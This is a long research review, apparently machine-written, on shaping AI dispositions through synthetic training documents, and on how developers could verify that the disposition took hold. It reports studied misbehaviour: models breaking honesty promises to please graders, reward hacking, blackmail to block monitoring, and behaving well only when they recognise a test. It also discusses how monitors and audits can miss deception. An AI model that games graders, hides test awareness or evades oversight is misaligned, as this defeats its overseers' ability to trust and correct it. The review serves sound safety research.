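The smallest model did not respond to the documents at any dose the researchers tried. It was capable of following the charter, and did so about 95% of the time after demonstrations that all followed it. The documents may still have had some hidden effect. When 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations favoured the charter, the version trained on 50 million tokens of documents followed it 26% of the time, versus 11% for the comparison model. A size threshold like the one for biographies would fit these results, but nobody tested this model with 190 million tokens.

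More documents mostly helped the other models, but the largest did no better with 1 billion tokens than with 190 million. Model size had no clear effect on how much data was needed. With 50 million tokens, the documents added 43 points to the 12-billion-parameter model's score and 36 points to the 27-billion-parameter model's. With 19 or 20 million tokens, they added 31, 14 and 31 points, in order of model size. Chance could explain much of this variation, since each figure comes from a single training run. Scores ranged from 26% to 43% even among the 27-billion-parameter comparison models, which were trained on no charter documents.

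The content of the later demonstrations mattered more than the amount of document data. With 1 million tokens of documents and 164 demonstrations that favoured the charter, the 12-billion-parameter model followed the charter 79% of the time. With 50 million tokens and only ambiguous demonstrations, it did so 65% of the time. With 50 million tokens and 164 demonstrations that favoured profit, the rate was 9%. After demonstrations that favoured profit, the largest model followed the charter 17% of the time with 1 billion tokens of documents, only slightly more than the 13% with 190 million.

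The researchers also compared a fixed amount of text with an amount proportional to model size, using documents about Python 4, a programming language they invented. This table shows how often models used the four rules that the later training examples left out.

| Model | 40 million tokens at every size | Tokens in proportion to size |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters | 8% | 9% (22 million) |
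| 31 billion | 26% | 24% (56 million) |
| 110 billion | 11% | 50% (200 million) |

The largest model clearly did better with more text, which is some evidence that larger models need more of it. But that model belongs to a different family from the other two, and its 200 million tokens included about five times as many distinct documents. Its overall success at writing Python 4 programs did not improve beyond 40 million tokens. The rules of an invented language are also more like the biographies Gu and colleagues used than like a disposition.

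Neither experiment tests the fixed-share rule for a whole corpus. The researchers started from models that others had pretrained and always mixed the documents with an equal amount of ordinary text, so they varied N and D but not T.

### A scaling law for the effort of alignment

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes a general way to measure such relationships. For each kind of risk, the "alignment burden" is the amount of some resource that a given method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. Canale models it as

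B(N) = a · N^α

where N is the model's size or another measure of its capability. If α is below 1, the burden grows more slowly than a budget proportional to N, so alignment takes a shrinking share of that budget. If α is above 1, it takes a growing share.

Canale tested this in a pilot on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. For risky dispositions that the models stated when answering two-choice questions, the exponent was 0.48. The largest model is 144 times the size of the smallest, and 144^0.48 ≈ 11, so correcting the largest took about 11 times as much compute. For sycophancy, the exponent was 0.89, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether scale helps.

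This pilot measured fine-tuning compute, not the number of documents. Compute is usually proportional to parameters times training tokens. If that holds for Canale's measure, an exponent of 0.48 means that the number of tokens needed changes with the number of parameters, N, as N^(0.48 − 1) = N^−0.52, so a model ten times as large would need only about 30% as many tokens. That would help a developer who wants to correct a finished model, but it doesn't show how many documents would give a model the disposition during pretraining.

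The exponent may also be higher for larger models. Canale proves that when a burden is the sum of several power laws, estimates of the exponent from small models are too low. Suppose one part of the burden starts at 100 and grows as N^0.3, while another starts at 1 and grows as N^1.2. At first the combined exponent is about 0.31. After a thousandfold increase in N, the faster-growing part makes up most of the burden and the exponent is about 1.05. In the pilot, the exponent for stated dispositions rose towards 1 among the larger models. The work is by a single author, and the disposition result held in a second family of models but depended on the smallest model in that family. Canale makes no claim about the most capable current systems.

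### Varying size, text and documents separately

Settling the question would require estimating both u and v. Researchers could pretrain models with 1, 4 and 16 billion parameters, each on 20 and on 80 tokens of ordinary text per parameter. They would add four amounts of documents to each combination, including none, and run each setup three times to measure chance variation. For each combination, they would then estimate the smallest amount of documents that halves the model's rate of misbehaviour. If that amount quadrupled whenever the ordinary text did, v would be 1 and the fixed-share rule would hold, while v would be 0 if the amount stayed the same.

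Tice and colleagues paid about $35,000 to train a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. If cost rises in proportion to parameters times tokens, all 72 runs would cost about $3 million, with three-quarters of that going to the runs that train the largest models on the most text. Adding documents partway through existing pretraining runs would be cheaper, and Souly and colleagues did this in some of their tests.

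The researchers would then put copies of every model through three kinds of post-training: ordinary conversations, the same conversations with 2% of examples favouring a conflicting motive, and reinforcement learning on difficult tasks. A modest number of documents might be enough after ordinary conversations, while no number might be enough after the conflicting examples. The Dispatch results suggest this pattern for models of up to 110 billion parameters. In that case, a developer would gain more from finding and removing the conflicting examples than from generating another billion tokens of documents.

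## How anyone could tell that a disposition took hold

After a developer trains a model on documents that describe a disposition, someone still has to check whether the model acquired it, usually by judging what the model does. But document training is of interest for work that people can't judge, such as choosing between two successor designs that nobody understands. If people can't tell a good choice from a bad one, they can't use the model's choice to confirm that the training worked. A developer who avoids grading outputs during training can therefore still face the same difficulty when checking the result.

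But checking has two advantages over training. A grader's mistake in a check gives the developer one wrong result, but the model can't learn to exploit it. Testers can also choose cases whose answers they already know. For example, OpenAI's impossible coding tasks require a running time no program can achieve, a solution too short to exist, or a predictive accuracy so high that the model may train on the test data to reach it. The tester doesn't need to understand the submitted code, because any program that passes must have cheated.

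A test loses much of its value once developers train on cases like it. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, results improved on that test but not on separate automated audits. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. If developers keep a test out of training and don't use it to choose between document sets, they can't remove a failure it reveals by training on similar cases. They have to find the cause, fix it another way and see whether the score improves.

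### From recall questions to automated audits

The table lists the common kinds of test, roughly in order of their distance from the documents.

| Test | What a pass makes unlikely | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recall questions | The model never learned the content | Whether the content affects what it does |
| Choices between two written actions | It can't pick out the better action | Whether it would think of that action unprompted |
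| Chat | It behaves well only when someone lists the options | Whether it acts the same way with tools, or when good conduct is costly |
| Simulated agent work | It misbehaves readily in scenarios of this kind | Whether it recognised the simulation, and what it does in other scenarios |
| Automated auditors | It has a common fault that a persistent questioner could find | Rare faults, and faults the auditor can't recognise |

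A developer who stopped after an early row of the table could easily be misled. Models trained on OpenAI's good-AI documents differed clearly from those trained on its bad-AI documents in written choices, but not on average in agent tasks. Two Dispatch models that gave similar answers also acted differently.

An automated auditor is a language model that invents a situation, plays the people in it and adapts to the tested model's replies. *Shallow Beliefs* used an auditing tool called Petri, with 101 of its 173 starting instructions and eight of its 38 scoring criteria. The instructions covered subjects from insider trading to the sabotage of a rival system, and the criteria included unprompted deception and reasoning that doesn't match the output. This tests far more situations than a fixed set of scenarios would. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran the conversations and scored them, so the audit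 would probably miss misconduct too subtle for that model to recognise.

Even a perfect record has limits. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that misbehaves in 0.3% of runs has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 independent runs without misbehaving. A thousand clean runs are therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 0.3%, but a model with that rate would misbehave about 3,000 times in a million similar situations. The estimate also doesn't apply to situations unlike the test. Kutasov and colleagues stress that Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on agentic misalignment doesn't guarantee that it is safe in other situations. They add that Anthropic's audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

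### Three measures of how deeply a model believes something

A model may repeat what its training documents state without relying on it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed three measures of what they call belief depth. They taught Llama 3.3 70B false facts and compared training on documents with using a persuasive prompt and with directly editing the parameters that store a fact. The 24 facts ranged from plausible recent events, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, to an inverse cube law of gravity.

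One test measured whether a model used a fact it had been given in distant inferences. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven. It should also estimate a higher maintenance budget for a bakery, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Models given the facts through documents or prompts generally passed, but models with edited parameters did not.

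When challenged, models trained on documents stating a false fact mostly kept believing it, while models prompted to believe it often gave it up. The researchers told each model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also had it criticise a text that stated the false fact, and debate another model that pointed out contradictions over four turns. Document-trained models sometimes tried to convert their opponent. Giving a document-trained Qwen model more time to reason made almost no difference.

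The last measure concerns the model's internal representation of the fact. As a model processes a statement, each layer produces a long list of numbers, h, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that estimates from those numbers whether the model represents the statement as true:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is a list of weights and b is a constant, both learned from statements the researchers already know to be true or false. The probe usually classified the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false.

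In a stricter version, the researchers looked for any pattern that could distinguish implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and used 20 facts they had not implanted as a comparison. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

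The blatantly false facts did worst on all three measures. A model trained on the inverse cube law rejected the law when asked to criticise a text about it, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku had when it saw both laws side by side. Slocum and colleagues caution that a probe's success doesn't prove disbelief, because the probe might be detecting the style of their synthetic documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

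These measures are harder to apply to dispositions. A probe for truth can show that a model represents "Claude reports its mistakes" as true, but not that the model will report its mistakes. The closer counterparts of the other two measures are good conduct in situations very different from those in the documents and good conduct under pressure.

*Shallow Beliefs* shows how much such tests can miss. Its model passed tests of both kinds and approved of its own hacks more than the original model did, yet the documents failed to prevent wider misalignment once it learned to hack. In one test before any reinforcement learning, the model had already become more willing to use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system, which was an early warning.

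By one proposed standard, a change in belief is deep if it predictably affects what a model learns next. A developer could test this by training a copy of the model on examples that fit several motives and seeing which motive it adopts. This takes more work than asking the model questions, but it can reveal associations that the model's answers don't.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

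A model disposed to do what its developers intend and a model disposed to seek a high score will act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these dispositions in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader.

They trained two copies of a model on matched sets of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader prefers one style of code and the developer prefers another, and in the other set the preferences are reversed. The difference between the copies is

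gap = rate of style X when the grader wants X − rate of style X when the developer wants X

The gap is large and positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows the developer, and near zero for one that ignores both. The documents describe only what each party prefers, because if they also described AI systems complying, the model might simply imitate them.

The documents must contrast the two parties' preferences. In early trials, they gave only one party's preference, and models inferred that others shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and inferred that the leadership wanted it too.

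To check the method, the researchers built three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap correctly identified whom each model aimed to please. They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has promised its supervisor to be honest but can finish the task only by breaking that promise.

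| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The odds of breaking the promise, meaning the chance of breaking it divided by the chance of keeping it, were about twice as high for the earlier version when the grader rewarded completion. For the later version they were about 68 times as high:

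(0.87 / 0.13) / (0.09 / 0.91) ≈ 68

Someone who tested only the copy that broke its promise 9% of the time might have thought it fairly honest. The tendency to follow the grader also rose on average during training across 14 programming tests, though the trend varied among them. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to hack its rewards raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

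This method avoids part of the verification dilemma, because researchers don't have to know which output is better, only whether changing the model's beliefs changes its output. They could use it on a model trained on documents about honest AI. They would teach one copy that graders reward admitting errors while the developers want reports that look clean, and teach another copy the reverse. If the model is honest for its own reasons, both copies should admit errors about equally often.

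A small gap may mean only that the model didn't recall the new belief during the task. Højmark and colleagues found that models recalled it only rarely in some settings. Even if the model did recall it, a small gap shows only that the model isn't following the grader, and it could still have some other bad motive.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test. Suppose it misbehaves 20% of the time when it doesn't recognise one and never when it does. If it recognises half of all tests, its measured rate is

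(1 − 0.5) × 20% = 10%

If training on documents about AI safety leads a model to recognize 90% of tests as tests, its measured rate of misbehavior falls to 2%, although its conduct outside tests hasn't changed. OpenAI's experiment didn't control for this. The risk is greater for document training than for many other methods, since documents about AI systems facing temptation resemble the tests that developers use.

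When Højmark and colleagues examined models' written reasoning, they found one model that chose the users' preference because it thought graders would reward that choice, and another that treated a mention of the grader's preference as a trap. This is one reason the researchers taught the beliefs through documents instead of stating them in the prompt.

A model can recognize that it is being evaluated without saying so in its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. To test tools that look for such signs, researchers need models they already know to have hidden awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* used document training on a 27-billion-parameter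 Qwen model for this purpose.

### Results that come from damage

Researchers test detection methods on "model organisms", which are models they have deliberately given a known fault. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (June 2026) argues that the training used to add the fault often damages these models in other ways. The group tested several public collections, including AuditBench, whose models have hidden habits such as flattery. Most of the organisms expressed less consistent preferences than the original models and followed instructions less well, even when they did well on a standard knowledge test. One AuditBench model used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%.

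Some of the models also repeated details from their training documents, which describe a fictional AI system called PRISM-4 made by a fictional laboratory called Nexus. Of 18,584 responses from models based on Qwen, 15.2% mentioned one of these names. In a sample of 300 such responses, 41% mentioned them with no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also described the model's hidden habit as a documented fact. If the sample is typical, about 6% of all the responses brought up the fictional system when the prompt had no connection to it.

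Damage like this can be mistaken for a successful experiment. An auditing tool may seem to uncover a secret when the model is only repeating its training documents, which a capable deceptive model would not do. Similarly, a model that keeps returning to stories about honest AI may look deeply honest in chat. Damage can also distort a comparison between two models. Højmark and colleagues discarded responses that contained garbled text or no valid solution. This is reasonable, but if one model fails more often on hard tasks, the two models' remaining responses no longer cover the same tasks.

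The extent of the damage is disputed. An AuditBench researcher replied that the team had trained the Qwen models without reasoning and in a new chat format, which probably explains the broken reasoning. The researcher added that the team's main results came from Llama models. Another commenter thought "fried" was too strong, because a model trained to flatter or to write poetically can be expected to follow instructions less precisely. Neither reply accounts for the repeated documents, and the second commenter agreed that the hidden habits were too conspicuous for testing auditors.

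Such repetition can also be useful. In a comment on Arcadia's post, a group of independent researchers described a way to find it. They have the trained model write many texts, then rank them by how much more probable each one is under the trained model than under a reference model. The top-ranked texts often reveal what the training added. A developer could run the same check after document training to see whether the model had learned a general habit or a few memorable phrases.

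### What internal activity can reveal

If outputs can mislead, an alternative is to look inside the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) does this with two other language models. One describes a set of activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original activations.

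Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods, which matters because nothing in the tool's training directly requires its descriptions to be accurate or even readable. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

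Changes inside a model can also show whether training removed a tendency or only hid it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared a model's neurons, the small units that make up much of it, before and after fine-tuning. This helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden. They also found that most of the methods they studied for making models forget dangerous knowledge about hacking seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Training on documents about good AI might likewise hide a bad disposition that an unusual prompt could still trigger.

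Developers increasingly need such methods because models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what they do. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

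Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team judges that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a main defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. For now, an internal sign of dishonesty is a good reason to investigate a model, but finding none is weak evidence that the model is honest.

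### Comparing models that differ only in their documents

None of these tests alone can show that the documents caused a result. A model may have been honest already, or later training may have made it honest. To isolate the documents' effect, a developer has to train models that differ only in their training documents. The developer should train the comparison model on the same amount of text about similar subjects, since mere exposure to the topic of AI safety might change a model's behaviour. OpenAI's bad-AI documents partly served this purpose.

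Matched models also need repeated training runs. In *Shallow Beliefs*, all four runs with the documents ended up more misaligned than all five runs without them. If the documents had no effect, any four of the nine runs would be equally likely to score highest. There are

9! / (4! × 5!) = 126

ways to choose four runs from nine, so the chance of this result is 1 in 126, or about 0.8%. With only one run of each version, as in the experiments by Tice and colleagues and OpenAI, the expected order would appear by luck half the time, however many questions each model answered.

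A developer could give matched models every test described so far, including the belief changes and the internal comparisons. If the model trained on good-AI documents did better only on tests close to those documents, it probably learned something narrow. But the comparison can't reveal a fault both models share, because it measures only differences. For example, both might deceive people in a situation that no test includes.

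### Trusting a model where no one can check

More tests don't help much if they share a weakness. Suppose that a developer thinks a model equally likely to be trustworthy or not. A trustworthy model always passes, and an untrustworthy one passes each test 30% of the time. If the tests are independent, three passes bring the odds to

1 / 0.3³ ≈ 37

to 1 in favour of trust. Now suppose that a fifth of untrustworthy models recognise every test and always pass. The same three passes give odds of only

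1 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3³) ≈ 4.5

to 1, and no number of further tests of this kind can raise them above 5 to 1. To get further, the developer needs a different kind of evidence, such as a way to detect the recognition itself.

Nobody can tell whether the AI has recommended the safer of the two successor designs. But people could train several copies of the AI to hold different beliefs about which design its graders favour, whether anyone will review its analysis, and whether the recommendation will affect its future. None of these beliefs bears on which design is safer, so if the recommendation changed with them, people would have good reason to reject it, even without understanding either design.

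If the recommendation stayed the same, people would want to know that the copies had really acquired the beliefs and had not recognised the exercise. They would also want a record from easier cases, in which nobody could judge the AI's recommendations at the time but later events showed whether they were right. A model that had reported unwelcome facts in such cases, when it would have benefited from concealing them, would deserve more trust than one that had only passed tests. It would deserve still more if similar models trained without the documents had concealed those facts, and if the difference had held as the models became more capable.

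This evidence would still come from cases in which the AI had little power. Under Carlsmith's distinction between safe and dangerous situations, these cases are safe ones, because none gives the AI a real chance to escape human control. The evidence could justify acting on the AI's advice when people can reverse the decision later. But people can't reverse a decision to create a successor whose goals they can no longer correct, and the tests now available fall well short of justifying that much trust.

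## Whether models might come to distrust documents written to shape them

A capable model might distrust and resent its developers if it realised that they had generated documents to shape its character. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2026, argues that training on such documents could in this way produce the scheming it is meant to prevent.

Language models are good at working out who wrote a text and why, an ability some researchers call "truesight". They should be able to spot synthetic documents easily, because nothing else in the training text refers to those documents. An invented news report about an honest AI, for example, exists only in the developer's collection, while a popular novel has reviews and arguments about it all over the web.

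The post suggests that a model that notices documents were written to shape it may interpret this through a familiar story. Parents who believe the world is full of dangerous knowledge raise their child on a false picture of it. The child finds out, resents them, breaks free and fights to liberate other children. The film *The Matrix* has a similar plot. The child's role would also fit real discussions the model has read, in which people plan to control AI systems because they don't trust them. Gaps left by filtering the training data could add to the model's suspicion. On the persona account, the model might then act as a character with a motive to deceive its makers.

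The post describes the argument as speculative. If it is right, the failure would be hard to predict, because the method would work well on moderately capable models and go wrong only once models understood their own situation.

### Whether models learn which sources to trust

The post's experimental evidence comes from *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, by Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023). They gave famous people random aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag that stands for a source and "xyz" is the alias. The training data also included questions about the aliases, with answers that agreed with the definitions for one tag (for example, that xyz was a queen) and contradicted them for the other.

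The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with both tags, but without any questions. Afterwards, it was better at answering questions about the new aliases whose definitions had carried the reliable tag. The tags were random strings, and favouring one of them did not lower the loss in this second stage. The first stage must therefore have changed how the model learned. The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters.

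The effect was small, and the researchers tested it only on toy datasets. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable tag, and the researchers aren't sure why.

Every definition in the experiment was artificial, and the model learned to favour the ones that helped it predict other text, so the experiment also doesn't show that models discount a text for being fabricated. Documents about well-behaved AI might lose influence, as the less helpful definitions did, if everything else the model reads about AI contradicts them. If later training is consistent with the documents, they would be more like the definitions the model favoured.

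An early commenter on the post, apparently a researcher on the experiment by Tice and colleagues, pointed to newer evidence from Slocum and colleagues, who measured how deeply models believe planted facts. They had Claude revise the training documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to no identifiable source. The choice of source made no difference to how strongly the trained models believed the facts. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken belief on some tests, but it also made many documents more generic.

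### Training on documents labelled as false

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether knowing about the method protects a model from it. They trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an Anthropic post about planting beliefs with synthetic documents, then used the method on that model and found that it worked as well as before.

The researchers then labelled every document, at the top, as synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. A longer version of the label also identified the false claims. The labels weakened the models' belief in outlandish claims, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. Yet when asked, the models easily recognised the labelled documents as false. The original Llama model also rated many of the unlabelled documents as highly synthetic, but still learned from them. After training, it rated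 them as more realistic than before, and in some cases more realistic than real web text.

The planted beliefs were blocked completely when Slocum and colleagues trained models on conversations in which the prompt listed the false facts and instructed the model to pretend they were true. Without that prompt, the trained models didn't hold the beliefs. The researchers suggest that the training affected only a character the model was playing and left its usual character unchanged. Training on documents about good AI systems could fail in a similar way, without the model rebelling. If the model treated the documents as an exercise in pretending, it might learn to play a good AI when the situation called for it and otherwise stay as it was.

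These results count against the idea that models automatically discount text they could recognise as fabricated. They don't show what attitude a model would have toward its developers, because the experiments measured only belief in factual claims. Also, most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, which is far less capable than current models.

The post's author made two further points in response, the first about quantity. Tice and colleagues generated about 11 billion tokens of documents. That is about 550 times the roughly 20 million that Slocum and colleagues used for each fact, and about 5,500 times the perhaps 2 million that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used. The author knows of no good study of what synthetic data on that scale does to a model's beliefs. However, synthetic documents made up only about 1% of the text that Tice and colleagues used, compared with half of the text that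 Slocum and colleagues used, so the documents might have been easier to notice in the smaller experiment.

Models represent outlandish planted facts differently from real knowledge, and a more capable model with a more detailed picture of the world might represent documents about good AI systems that way too. Slocum and colleagues found no sign of such a trend in models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, where larger models believed the planted facts at least as strongly as smaller ones. But a false fact about cake baking is easier to fit into a detailed picture of the world than millions of reports of AI systems that never existed.

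### When a model would have to notice

Another commenter questioned when a model could come to distrust the documents. To discount them as it read them, a model would have to understand its situation during pretraining or midtraining, which the commenter doesn't expect by default even in models much more capable than today's. Otherwise, it would have to remember the documents in rich detail and reason about them later. By then it would have trained on many other synthetic texts and would have no obvious reason to single these out. The documents would also have already served their purpose of giving reinforcement learning a good starting point.

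The author agreed that a base model has no settled personality that could become suspicious. But pretraining might lead the model to represent real and synthetic text differently, and the assistant that emerges in post-training could draw on that difference when it reasons about how it was made. It might single out the alignment documents because, unlike synthetic mathematics or programming exercises, they change its beliefs about the world.

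Models can recall some of what they were trained on. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values that was not in its prompt. Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed that the company had used the text in training. A single document about Claude's character is probably much easier to recall than any one of several million stories, though a model might still detect what the stories have in common.

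Slocum and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. Models asked if they held any surprising beliefs often named the planted fact. The researchers also said that they had recently trained a model on some information, and asked what it was. Models named the planted fact about equally often whether the researchers described the information as true or as false. The models could tell that the subject was prominent in their training, but this doesn't show that they had detected a deception.

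### Whether noticing would lead to resentment

Even a model that recognised the documents might not mind them. People often discover that their parents chose their storybooks to teach kindness, and few rebel over it. The researcher who replied to the post thought models would be less likely to resent documents that gave them a good starting point than to resent later alignment training if they lacked one. A model that already values honesty has reason to approve of whatever taught it honesty, while a model with other values would experience post-training as an attempt to replace them.

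Such approval would be weak evidence that the documents were fair, since they are partly meant to produce it. The author also replied that any paranoid character created by document training might be harder to remove than a fault from post-training, for the same reason that the good effects persist.

The persona calculation shows how common distrust would have to be to cancel the benefit. With the invented numbers used earlier, an agent hides its error 15.6% of the time without documents and 5.4% of the time with them. Suppose that in a share q of situations the model's distrust makes the scheming character 50% likely, which raises the rate to 36%. The documents do more harm than good if

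5.4 × (1 − q) + 36 × q > 15.6

which means that q is greater than one third. On these numbers, occasional distrust would leave the documents worth having. But an average can hide the worst case. If distrust appeared mainly in the most capable models, or when a model had a real chance to escape oversight, a much smaller share could outweigh the benefit.

### False reports, open fiction and stated values

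The post discusses synthetic documents as a group, but they differ in what a model could later discover to be untrue.

| Kind of document | Example | What could turn out to be untrue |
|---|---|---|
| False report | A news article about an AI agent that admitted a billing error, when no such agent existed | The event itself, and the impression that such events are common |
| Open fiction | A story, clearly presented as one, about an AI that accepts being switched off | No single statement, but many such stories could give a misleading idea of how AI systems usually behave |
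| Explanation of values | An essay on why Anthropic wants Claude to support human oversight | Whether Anthropic really wants this, and for those reasons |

The charge of deception applies most clearly to false reports. It is weaker for the "clearly fictional" stories that Kutasov and colleagues used, although they wanted those stories to change what the model expects of AI systems in general. If real systems behave much worse than the ones in the stories, the model will have learned inaccurate expectations even though the stories contain no false reports.

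The argument hardly applies to explanations of values, and the post recommends Claude's constitution as an example of honest training data. Anthropic wrote the constitution primarily for Claude, explains its reasoning, and admits that parts of the document will probably look wrong later. A model could still come to distrust the constitution if Anthropic's conduct or the model's training rewards contradicted it.

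According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the constitution to construct many kinds of synthetic training data. A document that states what Anthropic wants Claude to be like is true as long as Anthropic means it, but one that states what Claude is like is true only if the training succeeds.

### What honesty toward a model would involve

Some researchers want developers to be honest with AI systems because people may one day need to make agreements with them. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, by Lukas Finnveden, points out that developers control nearly everything a model sees and routinely test it in made-up situations, so a model has good reason to doubt any offer it receives. Finnveden allows exceptions to honesty. For example, developers might train a model on false information about weapons to make it harder to misuse. They could tell the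 model that some of what it had read about weapons was false, without saying which parts, and still keep most of the benefit.

That solution works better for documents about weapons than for documents about character. A model that knew only that some accounts of AI behaviour were invented might doubt the true ones too. Finnveden also lists the situations in which people would most need an AI to believe them, including when they want to show that they are likely to treat AI systems well. Invented articles about people treating AI systems well could make real evidence of it less convincing.

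Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns Finnveden's proposals into rules that a company could adopt. The company would reserve special tags for statements it guarantees to be honest. The draft doesn't forbid false statements in pretraining, even inside the tags, partly so that models can read real discussions of the policy. But the company would promise not to alter training data to exaggerate how well it keeps the policy. It could generate stories about honest AI systems, but not reports that it had kept promises it actually broke. Forethought thinks advanced models may be able to tell real online conversations from synthetic ones, which the backfire argument also assumes. It counts on this ability to make a public record of the policy more believable.

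Developers may not be able to hide the documents' purpose for long, because researchers publish their methods and later models are trained on those publications. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi argues that people now discuss the constitution so widely that Anthropic could not change it without future models learning of the change.

Both commenters wanted developers to tell models what the documents are for, and the post's author agreed. A simple note could explain that a story is invented and illustrates values the developer hopes the model will share. The results with labelled documents suggest that such a note would do little to weaken the training, since even a warning that a document was false often had no effect on what the model learned. Developers would have to word the note carefully, because an instruction to pretend could stop the model from learning the disposition.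 Using the same note on every document might also teach the model to associate good behaviour with the note, so it may be better to vary the wording or explain the purpose in separate documents.

### Giving more weight to real documents

A developer could avoid fabrication by repeating real documents that are likely to make a model more cooperative. One commenter on the post said that early proposals for alignment pretraining focused mainly on this. The commenter suspected that too few such documents exist, and the author guessed the same, but neither had counted them.

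The answer depends on how much of the existing text shows an AI system behaving well in a relevant situation. The filter that Tice and colleagues built flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data, or about 46 billion tokens. If 1% of that text showed such behavior (an invented share), it would come to about 460 million tokens, and a developer would have to repeat it about 12 times to match the 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents in the main experiment. If the share were 0.1%, it would take about 120 repetitions.

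Moderate repetition may be acceptable. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained on 2,000 documents, each repeated 20 times, believed plausible facts about as strongly as models trained on 40,000 documents once. For one outlandish claim, though, repetition lowered belief from 80% to 50%. GPT-3's poor results with copied chatbot descriptions suggest that repeating a text hundreds of times is riskier.

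Real documents also can't cover situations that have never occurred, such as an AI choosing between designs for its successor. The selection of real documents can mislead too. A model that read every report of an honest AI 12 times and every report of a dishonest one once would get a distorted picture from accurate sources. One commenter replies that a model has no reason to expect its training text to be a neutral sample of the world, because cost, quality and availability always determine what goes into it. Developers could add to the supply of real documents by publishing accurate records of how their deployed models behave, including failures.

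### How little anyone has tested

There is almost no direct evidence on either side. The post gives no example of a model that recognised synthetic documents and turned against its developers. Its critics have experiments on planted facts, but none on whether a highly capable model would resent documents about its own character. Kutasov and colleagues report better behaviour in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which is mildly reassuring, though the post also predicts early success.

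Researchers could test for this distrust by training three matched models, one on stories with a note explaining their purpose, one on the same stories without the note, and one without the stories. After identical post-training, they would show each model a true account of how it was trained, then measure whether it became more likely to deceive them or evade oversight. If only the model trained on unlabelled stories got worse, concealment would be the problem. If both models trained on stories got worse, explaining the purpose would not be enough. A reassuring result would apply only to models about as capable as the ones tested, so developers would need to repeat the experiment with each new generation.
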